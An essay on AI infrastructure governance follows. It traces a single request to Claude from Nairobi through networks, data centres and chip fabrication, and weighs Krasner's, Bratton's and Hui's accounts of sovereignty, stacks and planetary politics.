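# Planetary Thinking and the Limits of the Nation-State in Governing AI Infrastructure

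## Sovereignty, territory and the parts of AI infrastructure

Planetary thinking is political thought that starts from conditions spanning the whole Earth, such as the climate, rather than from relations between states. Some planetary thinkers have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), which runs on chips, data centres and trained models that are located in a few countries and owned by a few companies but serve users almost everywhere. They argue that the main political categories of the twentieth century, including sovereign territory, citizenship and the division between public and private, no longer describe who controls such a system. Sceptics reply that some states, above all the United States, control it rather well. The dispute involves terms from political theory and engineering that are rarely used together.

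### States and their territory

A nation-state claims to represent one people and to rule one bounded territory. Its defining attribute is sovereignty, whose core meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty*, is "supreme authority within a territory". Authority is a right to command and be obeyed, so a kidnapper who forces people to obey does not have it. Authority is supreme when no one inside the borders ranks above its holder. A police chief and a company director also give orders, but under laws they cannot change. Because sovereignty is territorial, people come under a state's rule by living within its borders, whatever nation they feel they belong to.

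The other categories depend on this territorial rule. Jurisdiction is the legal authority to make and enforce rules over persons, things and events. States ordinarily claim it over whatever happens inside their borders, and sometimes over persons, companies or goods elsewhere, which is called extraterritorial jurisdiction. Citizenship is membership in a state, and people keep it when they travel, so a Kenyan in Texas has to follow Texan law but remains a citizen of Kenya. The distinction between public and private separates the state, which holds authority, from the people and companies that own property and sign contracts under its laws. In the textbook model, each piece of land has one government, most people on it are that government's citizens, and the firms there obey its laws.

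### Four senses of sovereignty

"Sovereignty" can mean a state's recognised right to make final decisions within its domain or its practical ability to make them, and a state may have one without the other. *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) distinguishes four senses in common use.

International legal sovereignty is other states' recognition of a territory as an independent party that can sign treaties. Vattelian sovereignty, named after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's internal affairs. (Many writers call it Westphalian, as Krasner once did.) Domestic sovereignty refers to the structure of authority inside a state and how far officials can regulate what people do there. Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the border, whether goods, money, people, ideas or diseases.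 It concerns only control, so a state that fails to stop smugglers still has the right to stop them.

Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together", and his cases show how independent the four kinds of sovereignty are. Zaire in the 1990s kept its international recognition while its government lacked effective authority at home. The eastern European states of the Cold War also had recognition, although the Soviet Union had penetrated their domestic institutions. Somalia in the late 1990s could not regulate its own borders, but it could keep its Vattelian sovereignty as long as no outsider tried to run its internal affairs. The members of the European Union (EU) used one kind of sovereignty to give up some of another when, as recognised states, they signed treaties that set up a court and other institutions with authority inside their borders.

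*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI policies by the same four senses. It places rules that keep data inside a country under interdependence sovereignty, and international AI partnerships under international legal sovereignty. Under domestic sovereignty it includes the claim of Indigenous nations within Canada, against the state, to own and control data about themselves. Its example of the exclusion of outsiders comes from South Korea, where GPT-4, a model from the American company OpenAI, described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed with Japan. The answer contradicted the government's position and spurred Korean efforts to build national models. This example fits the category only loosely, because Krasner's sense concerns authority, and a chatbot may have influence but has no right to command anyone. A foreign government that can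 order the chatbot's owner to cut off Korean users fits better, though even that order binds the supplier and not the Korean state.

The textbook model is often called the Peace of Westphalia, after the settlement that ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. Krasner holds that the treaties had almost nothing to do with the model. Vattel and the philosopher Christian Wolff formulated the principle of non-intervention more than a century later, and the United States did not formally accept it until the 1930s. Rulers have breached the model throughout, sometimes by agreement, as in human rights accords, and sometimes because a stronger state threatened them or left them no choice. Private creditors have also had a role in governing other countries, as when committees of bondholders regulated financial activities in some Balkan states in the nineteenth century. Other scholars still defend 1648 as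 a turning point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that intervention over religion became exceedingly rare after it. But Krasner's history raises the standard of proof for claims about AI. There was never an age of intact sovereignty, so a foreign company's presence deep inside a country's digital systems is not evidence that such an age has ended. To show that the old categories no longer fit AI, one has to find a case where those categories, even in combination, fail to identify who decides.

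*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) describes two ways to understand the line between public and private. In the first, sovereignty is an institution open only to states, and a government asserts it by subjecting technology companies to its rules, as the EU does with its AI Act. In the second, sovereignty is a practice, and a government may need companies to carry it out. India has declared that it must have its own "sovereign AI", and the American chip designer Nvidia regards its products as integral to such plans. Yew and colleagues are wary of the second arrangement because companies now sell "sovereign" clouds and language models to governments and may end up defining the term, although no company has sovereign territory.

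### One request, from laptop to chip factory

Suppose a bookkeeper in Nairobi asks an accounting program to explain an odd invoice. The program runs on a laptop but sends the question to Claude, a family of AI models from the American company Anthropic.

The bookkeeper owns the laptop, and telecommunications companies operating under Kenyan law own the first stretch of network. Kenya could order these companies to block the service, or forbid firms to send customer records abroad. South Korea's data protection authority has intervened at this point, investigating the Chinese AI company DeepSeek for sending Korean users' data overseas. Such powers would let Kenya stop the bookkeeper's question from leaving the country, but not compel anyone at the other end to answer it.

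Outside Kenya the question travels through optical cables, usually owned by telecommunications or technology companies. A state can interrupt a cable where it comes ashore on its territory. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, counts these networks among the things a country must control to run AI on its own terms, because their capacity, their delays and the jurisdictions they cross limit what is feasible. He works for Ciena, a supplier of optical networks, but wrote in a personal capacity.

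The question then reaches servers run by Anthropic or by a cloud company that sells Claude. The bookkeeper never receives the model itself, which consists of weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough compute (processing power) can run the model. The weights of an open-weight model are free for anyone to download, but Claude is available only through hosted access, which means users reach it over the internet while Anthropic or a cloud provider keeps the weights. Anthropic can therefore refuse a customer, and Anthropic's home state can order it to.

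On 12 June 2026, the United States government sent Anthropic an export control directive, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. This directive barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. An Associated Press story published that evening by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI. The Commerce Department later lifted them, and access began to return on 1 July, according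 to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The order was based on citizenship rather than territory, so it treated a bookkeeper in Nairobi and a Kenyan engineer in Anthropic's own offices the same way. Because a network address roughly indicates where a user is but not their citizenship, the rule about foreigners in effect applied to everyone.

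If no such order is in force, a setting determines where the computation happens. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, a guide for programmers, the default value is "global", which lets the work run in any available geography. The only other value is "us", which costs 1.1 times as much on recent models, so no setting on Anthropic's own service keeps the work in Kenya. Stored data has a separate setting, with the United States as its only option. The maker of the accounting program can choose the value without having to tell the bookkeeper. Google Cloud, which also sells access to Claude, lets customers choose a single cloud region (a cluster of linked data centres that a provider sells as one location), the United States or the EU as a whole, or anywhere in the world with spare capacity.

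Anthropic probably does not own the data centre. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, used the prospectus for the company's stock market listing to identify its main suppliers as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with further capacity from Elon Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic's own software assigns work to different chips across these providers. The three big cloud companies also invest in Anthropic, buy its products and compete with it, and Anthropic warns in the prospectus that they could put their own computing needs first. A private owner, as well as a government, could therefore delay the bookkeeper's request or leave no capacity for it. Anthropic has begun to arrange data centres of its own, but outside partners will secure the land and power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the compute.

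The state where a data centre stands can refuse it a building permit, a grid connection or water for cooling, and can send officials inside. Cruzes observes that a decision about compute can end up depending on a water permit. The state's leverage varies with the kind of work the data centre does. Training a model ties thousands of chips together so closely that operators can hardly move it, whereas inference, in which a trained model answers questions, is moderately portable. These ratings are qualitative, but if they are right, a host state that obstructs inference may only send it to another country, while one that obstructs a training run can do lasting damage.

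Inside the data centre, an accelerator, a chip designed for the calculations that AI needs, processes the question. Anthropic (2026), announcing a deal with Google and the chip company Broadcom, listed three kinds: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. In October, Forlini added GPUs from AMD. All four firms are American, so the United States can restrict sales of the chips as well as access to the model. Most of the new capacity in the Google deal will also be in the United States. In this common case, the same country is home to the developer, the data centre and the chip designer.

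The last step, chip manufacturing, again leads outside the United States. Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. It is less clear who manufactures Amazon's chips. Amazon did not name the manufacturer when it presented Trainium3 in December 2025, and Fortune (2025) could only list TSMC, Marvell and Intel as companies Amazon had used before. Taiwan has ordinary territorial authority over the factories on its soil and over what leaves its ports. Those factories depend on lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones, and the Dutch government licenses their export.

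Only some of these powers could affect the bookkeeper today. Washington's order took the models away within hours, and a host state could cut the power to a building about as fast. If the Netherlands held back a lithography machine, or Taiwan a shipment of chips, the accelerators already in place would still answer her question. The effect would come later, when companies could not build new capacity. Any of several governments along the route can block the request, but a Kenyan government that wanted to guarantee the service would need the cooperation of nearly all of them, and of the companies too. Cruzes distinguishes legal sovereignty, which consists of jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to see what a system is doing, decide, and act on it. Kenya has plenty of legal sovereignty inside its own borders but almost no operational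 sovereignty over this request.

The layers in this account are based on ownership and engineering. The design theorist Benjamin Bratton divides the same infrastructure differently in the Stack, his six-layer model of planetary computing.

### International, global and planetary

Authority over such a chain could rest with single states or with something larger, and the terms for the larger options are easy to confuse. An international agreement is one between states, such as the Genocide Convention of 1948, in which states promised one another to refrain from genocide and to punish it. An intergovernmental body can bind a member state only as far as that state consents. NATO is intergovernmental because it acts by consensus, so any member can hold up a decision. A supranational body can bind its members even when some of them object. The EU does this in the many fields where its governments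 decide by qualified majority, and outvoted countries still have to apply the law. States consent to this system when they join, and they can leave, as the United Kingdom did after its 2016 referendum.

"Global" and "planetary" describe the reach of a thing, not the powers of an organisation. Something is global if people have extended it across the world, like the Google Cloud option that sends a query wherever there is capacity. It may have one owner, and a government can still block it at the border. Something is planetary if it is a condition of the Earth as a physical whole, regardless of borders. Carbon dioxide from a gas plant that powers a data centre in Texas mixes into the same atmosphere that Kenyan farmers depend on, whatever agreements either government has signed. By this test, AI's emissions are planetary, but its chips, buildings and cables seem only global, because each is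 in a state's territory or belongs to someone a state can summon to court. Planetary thinkers have to show why the infrastructure as a whole should count as more than global.

Their opponents also face a difficulty. Answering the bookkeeper's question depends on Kenyan networks, American model weights, a data center that may be in a third country, and chips made in Taiwan. When these parts fall under different authorities, it is unclear which of the old categories still shows who decides.

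## Bratton's argument that computing has its own political geography

Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego, thinks the textbook map of states, which divides the Earth's surface into side-by-side areas with one government each, is incomplete. In his account, computing also divides the world into stacked layers, and whoever controls a layer can set rules for users in many countries. Both divisions apply to the bookkeeper in Nairobi, who lives under Kenyan law and uses Claude under Anthropic's terms.

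Bratton set out the idea in an essay, *The Black Stack* (Bratton, 2014), and then in a book, *The Stack: On Software and Sovereignty*. In engineering, a stack is a set of hardware and software layers with fixed rules for how each layer passes information to its neighbours. Engineers can replace copper wire with optical fibre in one layer, for example, and the other layers keep working. Bratton extends the term to all the computing on Earth, including the mines and power stations that supply it. He claims that this system "distorts and deforms" the political geography of territorial states and produces new territories.

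### Six layers

The bottom layer, Earth, consists of the minerals, metals and energy that computing consumes. AI's most urgent need is electricity. *Benjamin Bratton on Planetary Computation's Next Phase*, an article adapted from the book's tenth-anniversary edition, suggests that this demand may at last make new kinds of nuclear power worth building. The next layer, the Cloud, consists of data centres, cables and the platforms that companies run on them. Claude and other models that people use through hosted access belong to this layer. In the City layer, people encounter computing as they move around, for example when they ride in a driverless car.

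The Address layer gives a unique name or number to each person, object or event that the system handles. The accounting program, for example, has to send a key identifying its account before Claude will answer. Addresses also affect what AI can learn, because they help determine which parts of the world become data. The Interface layer, which includes chat windows, turns what a user wants into commands for the layers below. The User layer is at the top, and a User is any agent that can send purposeful signals down through the layers and receive them back. Bratton's examples of nonhuman Users include an algorithm, a robot and "a tree with a sensor on it", and he describes a passenger in a driverless car as sitting inside another User.

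Bratton calls the whole system an "accidental megastructure" because its parts work together as one enormous construction that nobody planned. Companies, engineers and governments built power grids, phones and cloud platforms for separate purposes, and shared standards let them connect. McKenzie Wark, reviewing the book for Public Seminar (2016), gives the example of TCP/IP, the internet's basic rules for moving data, which could accommodate unplanned growth. Wark also argues that because the layers are partly independent, each can have a different form of government.

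Bogost (2017), in *Ian Bogost reviews The Stack*, asked whether the Stack's layers are natural, analytical or merely rhetorical, and whether the internal combustion engine or agriculture might have the same structure. Bratton answers the first question by calling the Stack "less a map than a heuristic framework", a tool for noticing patterns. That is reasonable, but it limits what the layers can explain. If they are a way of sorting companies, machines and laws, any pressure on the state system has to come from those things rather than from the layers. The Address layer suggests a reply to the engine comparison. An engine runs for anyone who has the key, whereas a cloud platform identifies each user and can refuse one while serving another, as a border official does.

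### Platforms and states grow alike

Bratton argues that early states drew authority from supplying food, and that modern states added energy, infrastructure, legal identity, reliable maps and credible currencies. Cloud platforms now offer versions of many of these. A Google login serves as identification on other companies' websites, and people find their way with a company's map. People use these services because they are convenient, and give up their attention and data in return, so Bratton calls the bargain "more extractive than constitutional". He regards platforms as a third kind of institution beside states and markets. A platform imposes the same rules on everyone who takes part, as a state does, but leaves them to decide what to do under those rules, as a market does.

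States are changing too. They have always gathered information about their populations, and they increasingly use cloud technology to do it. *Hemispherical Stacks*, a programme of Antikythera, the think tank that Bratton directs, cites Estonia's "e-citizenship" scheme, which gives foreigners a state-issued digital identity but not actual citizenship. A state that offers such a service has customers outside its territory, much as a platform does.

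This differs from the old prediction that states will wither away. In 2014 Bratton summarised that prediction as a state reduced to "a well-armed health insurance scheme with its own World Cup team". He thought it might still come true in the long run, but found it as brittle as the opposite view, that the cloud is simply the state under another name. He has since become firmer, and in the *Introduction* to a collection of fictional scenarios, he, Chen and Likavčan deny that states are withering away at all. Antikythera goes further, describing states as perhaps the most important creators of new digital territory and their steering as "paramount" for now.

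Performing a state's functions does not give a company a state's authority. Google can lock people out of accounts they depend on, but it cannot issue a passport, and nobody has a duty to obey it beyond the contract they accepted. Scannell, in *Architectures of Managerial Triumphalism*, makes this point against Bratton's phrase "machine as the state". Scannell allows that some machines exert sovereign power, but argues that no machine is really a state. Bratton says more carefully that "functional governance", if not necessarily politics, moves into technical systems at the expense of legal institutions. In Krasner's terms, platforms take over some of the practical control that belongs to domestic sovereignty, but they do not acquire international recognition or a right to rule.

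### One Stack becomes several

In the early 2010s, Bratton was most interested in the conflict between Google and China, in which he saw a state defending its borders against a company whose network operated regardless of them. In the book's 10th anniversary edition (Bratton, 2026), he describes two large changes since then, which he calls multiplication and replacement.

Multiplication means that the single planetary system has split into "hemispherical stacks", a term Bratton coined in a 2017 lecture in Berlin. He lists Chinese, American, Indian and EU stacks, while the *Introduction* adds one in the Gulf and says Europe "perhaps" has one. Each bloc tries to secure its own minerals, energy, chips, cloud platforms and data. China blocks Facebook and Twitter, Huawei cannot get American carriers to sell its phones, and Apple keeps data on servers in China. Bratton once saw a company confronting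 a state, but he now sees groups of states and companies confronting one another. According to Antikythera, this could lead to a "Galapagos effect", in which AI systems trained on each bloc's data diverge like species on separate islands.

Replacement means that AI changes the contents of every layer. The chips, power supplies, software and habits of the past fifty years suited ordinary programs, and Bratton expects them all to be rebuilt around AI. In 2014 he already counted sensors, financial algorithms and robots as Users. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, are now joining them. An agent blurs the top two layers, because it is an Interface for the person who instructs it and a User of the systems it operates. Bratton thinks human-level agents will almost certainly far outnumber people. Agents also fit poorly into the categories of citizen and foreigner. An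 agent can have an account but has no nationality, so a citizenship rule like Washington's June directive could apply to it only through the person or firm it works for.

### Gardels's sovereign AI zones

In *A Diverse World Of Sovereign AI Zones*, Gardels expects a range of AI systems, each adapted to the society that builds it, rather than a contest between two giant blocs. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which houses Antikythera. His main example is Vietnam. According to the writer Dang Nguyen, Vietnam has adopted neither American nor Chinese AI as its standard and is building its own language models, cloud infrastructure and training data, which Nguyen calls "a third stack". Gardels compares this to the non-aligned movement of the 1950s and 1960s, when newly independent countries tried to avoid taking sides in the Cold War. Open-weight models make this easier because a country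 can inspect and retrain them without asking the developer for access.

Gardels also expects the models' output to differ between zones. He asked Kai-Fu Lee, a leading Chinese AI entrepreneur, whether state censorship would distort models trained in China. Lee replied that every cultural zone would censor something: criticism of the Communist Party in China, sensitive speech about race and gender in the West, and blasphemy in the Islamic world.

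A model can follow Vietnamese norms in every answer and still depend on American accelerators, whose sale the US government can restrict. Gardels's list of what Vietnam is building does not include chips. Holding the weights itself protects Vietnam from a developer that withdraws access, but not from a shortage of the hardware it needs to expand. Gardels's zones therefore describe who decides what a model may say more convincingly than who can keep it running.

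### Whether the blocs restore the territorial state

Bratton believes the past decade has vindicated him. Antikythera's *The Singularity will not be Singular + The Stack Decade* (2026) advertised his anniversary lecture with the subtitle "Told You So". But governments split the network with territorial tools, such as app bans and rules about where companies store data. If governments can restrict platforms in this way, platforms have hardly displaced them.

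In FARSIGHT's interview *Governing the Megastructure*, Bratton rejects the word "splinternet" and prefers "multipolar computation", because he considers the internet's division a feature of planetary computing, not a retreat from it. He argues that while states were fencing off parts of the internet, their ability to govern came to depend more on systems outside their direct control.

The reply is less convincing because the original theory allowed for almost any outcome. In 2014 Bratton wrote that platforms might overwhelm states, that states might absorb the platforms' functions, or that the two might diverge, "or all of the above, or none of the above".

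A better test is whether a bloc's limits match the borders of the states in it. If the territorial order had returned, each government would decide for its own territory. The June directive cut off customers in Kenya, whose government had no part in the decision, so the American stack covers places that the United States does not rule. This supports Bratton's view that authority over computing does not follow national borders. The directive also counts against his suggestion that a company like Google could act as a global sovereign, because the company in this case obeyed its home state. The division into blocs has strengthened the United States as a territorial state but has done little to strengthen Kenya.

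Strong states have long made decisions for weaker ones. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party, built a theory on such arrangements, in which a leading power dominates a "large space" beyond its own territory and keeps rivals out. Bratton draws on Schmitt while calling his history flawed, and the philosopher Yuk Hui uses the idea in his own way. Computing changes the shape of these spaces, since the countries in an American stack need not be neighbours of the United States or of each other. Maritime empires also had scattered possessions, but the US government could exert control by sending a letter to a company, without the ships and garrisons those empires needed.

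### Explanation or new label

Bratton's boldest claim is that the division of geopolitics into several poles and the division of computing into several stacks "are the same thing". He reasons that building the systems that carry a modern society's information, energy and money is part of building the society itself, not something the society does after it already exists. This is plausible as a claim about dependence, but if the two divisions are identical, neither can cause the other. That would rule out asking whether the rivalry between Washington and Beijing led to chip controls or the controls deepened the rivalry, questions whose answers matter to policy.

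The poles of computing also differ from the powers in world politics. In the FARSIGHT interview, Bratton named the United States, Europe, Russia and China as the poles of computing. Russia does not appear in either of the later lists, though it remains a power in world politics.

The lists have no clear rule for what counts as a stack. Few places qualify if a stack must include every layer from minerals to users. Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* finds that the United States and China dominate the full range of AI components. EuroStack, a European initiative for digital independence, concedes that it cannot build a challenger to the leading American language models. If a few layers are enough, Vietnam qualifies, but so do many other countries. Lovink (2020), in *Principles of Stacktivism*, warned that "the stack" had become a catch-all term at risk of meaning nothing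 in particular.

The word "stack" also has commercial uses. Yew and colleagues argue that describing sovereignty as a stack of components can turn it into a technical problem that Nvidia and the large cloud companies offer to solve. They are writing about the industry's AI stack rather than Bratton's six layers, but their concern also applies to any government that counts the layers it has bought without checking who can switch them off.

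Bratton disagrees with how others use the concept of the Stack. According to the summary of her essay in the Berggruen Institute's *Collana dei Tre Oci*, Francesca Bria, who initiated EuroStack, argues that Europe will have no say in the future unless it reclaims sovereignty over the Stack. She uses a theory about the limits of territorial states as a plan for strengthening a territorial power. In *Is European AI A Lost Cause?*, Bratton objects that her diagram adds AI as a final layer on top of an older design, which Europe should have built fifteen years ago. He also thinks Europeans confuse three kinds of sovereignty: a user's access from anywhere, a citizen's wish to keep personal data at home, and a state's right to set its own policies. Open-source software such as Linux serves users everywhere because no state controls it.

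### The missing voters

Scannell's main complaint is political. Bratton presents the book as a design brief, but Scannell cannot tell who it is for, and he finds in it a manager's confidence that engineers and institutions will fix the system's dangers. He also objects that Bratton says little about democracy or the people the system harms.

Bratton has answered a related charge, that he favours authoritarian rule by technology. He says his critics recognise only two positions, for surveillance or for freedom. During the Covid-19 pandemic he wanted governments to follow the virus as it moved through populations, which he distinguishes from watching individuals more closely. That clarifies what he would monitor but not who would decide. He comes closer to addressing this when he writes about Europe. He says it may put AI under "democratic control" but has no right to be spared the consequences,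 which he expects to include greater reliance on American and Chinese platforms.

Kenyan voters do not have even that choice over most of the layers their bookkeepers use. In 2014 Bratton proposed placing governance in the interfaces that connect users, and dismissed parliamentary representation as an "obtuse chain". Scannell quotes a similar passage from the book and admits he cannot picture the political subject it describes. A parliament gives voters a way to remove the people in charge, but Bratton does not explain how users of an interface would do so under his proposal.

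## Hui's argument that political forms depend on technology

In *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024), the philosopher Yuk Hui treats the state itself as a product of technology, whereas Bratton asks what computing does to states. Hui first trained as a computer engineer, according to Kunstkritikk's *Planetary Thinking*. The Berggruen Institute, which houses Bratton's think tank, supported Hui's research in 2021 and 2022, but his worry differs from Bratton's. He fears that rival powers are all building the same kind of machine, so which of them wins matters less than people suppose.

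### The argument in six steps

The book takes a long route through German and French philosophy to reach a fairly compact argument:

1. Political forms such as the city-state, the empire and the nation-state are technological phenomena. Tools and ways of organising labour make each form possible, and each form limits what people do with technology.
2. Each form also needs a way of knowing that makes it seem reasonable, such as the belief that a state works like a clock or like a living body. Hui calls this a political epistemology.
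3. The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel justified the nation-state as a living whole, but that unity stops at the border, and machines can now imitate living wholes.
4. Carl Schmitt proposed his "large space", or *Großraum*, as a successor, but it repeats the nation-state on a bigger scale.
5. Enlarging the state once more will therefore not produce a planetary politics, which needs new ways of knowing.
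6. Ways of knowing depend on tools, so people have to develop more than one kind of technology.

### Machines made of people

Hui takes his idea of the state as a machine from Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology, who called the organised labour of early kingdoms a "megamachine" whose parts were people. In e-flux's *An Introduction to Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui follows Mumford in dating the first megamachine to the end of the fourth millennium BC, when Egypt, Mesopotamia and other societies combined royal, military, bureaucratic and economic roles into one apparatus. Industry later replaced many of these people with machines, and software now does some of the clerical work.

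In Hui's account, political forms also constrain technology, so inventions alone do not determine politics. This makes the theory more believable but weakens its conclusion. The nation-state survived the telegraph, the aeroplane and the atomic bomb, so the arrival of AI does not by itself show that the nation-state is finished.

Chapter 6 of *Machine and Sovereignty* gives a more specific reason. Officials usually lack the knowledge to steer technical systems, and their attempts can misfire, as when keyword censorship blocks politicians' own words. The state loses power as officials end up negotiating over systems they cannot direct, and it then interrupts the economy to regain that power. Hui thinks this explains the retreat from globalisation. Washington's June directive fits the pattern, but Anthropic complied at once, and the state does not look weak if it can interrupt the economy that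 easily.

### Hegel's living state

In a mechanism such as a clock, one part pushes the next, while in an organism the parts maintain one another, which is why a body can heal a cut. Political writers have used both as models of the state. Ernst Kapp, a nineteenth-century follower of Hegel, thought a state grew more despotic the more mechanically it was governed, and freer the more organically it governed itself.

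In Hegel's own version, from 1820, people pursue private interests in the market, and these interests would pull society apart if laws and an educated civil service did not bind them into a whole. He believed that people could be free only inside such a state, because outside it they would be at the mercy of one another's arbitrary wishes. He also thought there had to be several states. On Hui's reading, as De Boer (2025) explains in *Technology and the Task of Planetary Thought*, this was because if there were only one state, it would mistake its own peculiarities for universal truths.

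Hegel, however, found no larger organism that united states with one another. He held that treaties last only as long as each party wants to keep them and that war settles disputes that treaties cannot. His theory explains what unites the citizens of Prussia, but it helps little with an atmosphere that all countries share or a computing service whose parts fall under several governments.

The other limit is technical. In the 1940s Norbert Wiener and others founded cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and living things. A thermostat measures the effect of its own heating and adjusts the heating in response, and more complex systems revise their own rules based on results. These machines regulate themselves, which Hegel's contemporaries thought only organisms could do. Calling a state organic therefore no longer distinguishes a free state from an automated one.

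Hui thinks cybernetics could lead in two directions. Governments could perfect the nation-state with a network of AI systems that replace Hegel's civil servants. Or people could build what he calls a "digital earth", in which the nation-state is one administrative power among others. He admits that the first has so far made the second almost impractical, and that the 21st century still seems to be a century of nationalism.

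### Schmitt's large spaces

Schmitt worked for the Nazi regime. He joined the party in May 1933, published a defence of Hitler's political murders in 1934 and organised a conference against Jewish influence in German law in 1936. The SS then attacked him as an opportunist and he lost his party posts, but he kept his Berlin professorship until 1945. He presented the *Großraum* in a lecture on 1 April 1939, about two weeks after German troops occupied Prague. His model was the Monroe Doctrine of 1823, in which the United States told European powers to stay out of the Americas. Applied to Europe in 1939, the doctrine meant that Britain and the United States should leave the continent to Germany.

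Elden, in *Reading Schmitt geopolitically*, traces English-speaking scholars' interest in these ideas to the 2003 translation of Schmitt's *The Nomos of the Earth*. *Nomos* is Greek for law, but Schmitt used it for the taking and dividing of land that comes before any written law. People need surveying, fences and ships to do this, so Hui describes nomos as a technical activity first and a legal one second. Schmitt thought new technology periodically forces a new division. In his view, sea power had produced one order, and aircraft and long-range missiles would require another, in which small states could no longer protect themselves.

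In his earlier essay *For a Planetary Thinking*, Hui (2020) extends this history to the present and argues that power lies in infrastructure rather than parliaments. He notes that even euro banknotes show infrastructure instead of portraits of historical figures.

However, Werber (2023) finds in *Zweimal Großraum* that Schmitt used the term *Großraum* in two incompatible ways, once for the taking of land and once for industrial networks through which a totalitarian power controls a large area. Schmitt borrowed the word partly from the planning of long-distance electricity and gas supply. Only the network sense suits AI, because American control over access to Claude does not involve taking anyone's land.

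Hui regards Hegel and Schmitt as adversaries whose ideas he has to work through, and says he does not share their opposition to democracy. But he values Schmitt's claim that politics requires someone who can decide when an emergency suspends the normal rules. Schmitt feared that without such a sovereign, the state would become an administrative machine. Guilhot (2020) objects to this use of Schmitt as an antidote to technology, arguing that in the 1960s and 1970s, cybernetic models of decision-making helped support the independence of politics that Schmitt was defending. If Guilhot is right, automated administration and sovereign decisions can strengthen each other. Hui comes close to saying this when he observes that present-day states renew their emergency powers while automating their offices.

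Hui mainly criticizes the *Großraum* because nothing in it protects differences. Japanese philosophers of the Kyoto School used the concept during the Second World War to describe Japan's Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere. The Russian nationalist Alexander Dugin now uses it for a Eurasian bloc that, on Hui's account, would reach from Siberia to Taiwan. Both presented their bloc as resistance to Western empire. But for Koreans in 1942 and Ukrainians today, the empire that matters is the neighboring power leading the bloc.

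### Neither several poles nor one ruler

The same criticism applies to a world with two or more great powers. Hui wrote in 2020 that when a subordinate country overtakes a dominant one, this changes "only the configuration of power". The new leader competes with the same tools for the same markets. If the United States, China and the EU each build larger data centres because the others are doing so, there are more great powers, but each still plans around its rivals. A planetary politics would have to start from conditions they share, and Hui thinks that governments that consider only state interests will reduce it to ordinary international politics.

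Schmitt distrusted no idea more than replacing the rivals with a single world authority. He argued that humanity has no enemy on this planet, so a power that claims to fight on its behalf has to treat its opponents as less than human. "Whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat," he wrote in *The Concept of the Political*, adapting a phrase of the French anarchist Proudhon. He also saw the League of Nations as a cover for the interests of the victors of the First World War. Schmitt applied this suspicion selectively, since he later served a government that did treat whole peoples as less than human. It can still be fair to ask of any institution who acts in humanity's name and who benefits.

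Hui objects to a world ruler because having one would make everyone more alike. He criticises Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit thinker who expected technology to join human minds into a "super brain", for mistaking the spread of Western thought for universal love. He also dislikes the idea of a worldwide vote by smartphone, because voters would choose between A and B, perhaps arbitrarily, and lose the possibilities left off the ballot.

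Hui also does not think that a bigger political body would be wiser. He draws on the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who described machines as artificial organs in a 1914 speech. Bergson said that industry had suddenly enlarged humanity's body but not its soul, and that this mismatch led to war. This is a weak explanation of the First World War, because Sweden and Switzerland had also industrialised and stayed out of it. Bergson's remedy was a kind of mysticism, meaning the ability to see the limits of one's own civilisation and turn it in another direction. Hui keeps the word "mysticism", so it is understandable that Zaitsev (2025), in *Machines, Spirits, and Planetary Futures*, finds theological echoes in his politics.

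In *Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui suggests that a political form beyond the state could also be smaller than the state, such as a city, a town or a village. A town can refuse a data centre the water it needs, but it can do very little about chip exports or the carbon dioxide from a power station elsewhere. Hui gives no rule for deciding which matters belong to the town and which to something larger.

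### Many technologies instead of one

Instead of a larger state, Hui proposes technodiversity, the development of different technologies for different places and purposes. Kunstkritikk describes it as including forgotten techniques as well as new ones. The theory comes from the French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who distinguished technical tendencies, which appear everywhere, from technical facts, which vary from place to place. For example, wheels are round in every civilisation that has them, but the Inuit use different knives to cut up a whale and a caribou, and religious tradition influences the handle of a Lapp spoon.

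Hui adds that such differences also come from a people's cosmology, their picture of the world and their place in it. He calls technologies that embody a cosmology "cosmotechnics". He thinks two centuries of industrial and military competition have destroyed much of this variety, because societies that did not adopt foreign machines risked defeat and colonisation. He wants people to create new differences as well as protect old ones.

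Hui connects technodiversity with biodiversity and with "noodiversity", the variety of ways of thinking. Tools help preserve a way of thinking, which in turn affects how people treat other species. Pesticides illustrate the connection, because the same chemistry can do good in one place and cause disaster in another.

It is harder to see where an accelerator fits. Training a large model means repeating the same few calculations an enormous number of times, so any country that designs a chip for them is likely to arrive at something similar. Countries have more room to differ in what a model is for, what data it learns from and who sets its rules. Ideas about computing have also varied. The notes to *Machine and Sovereignty* mention a volume by Hui that reconstructs how cybernetics developed in the Soviet Union, Poland, China, Japan and Latin America, among other places.

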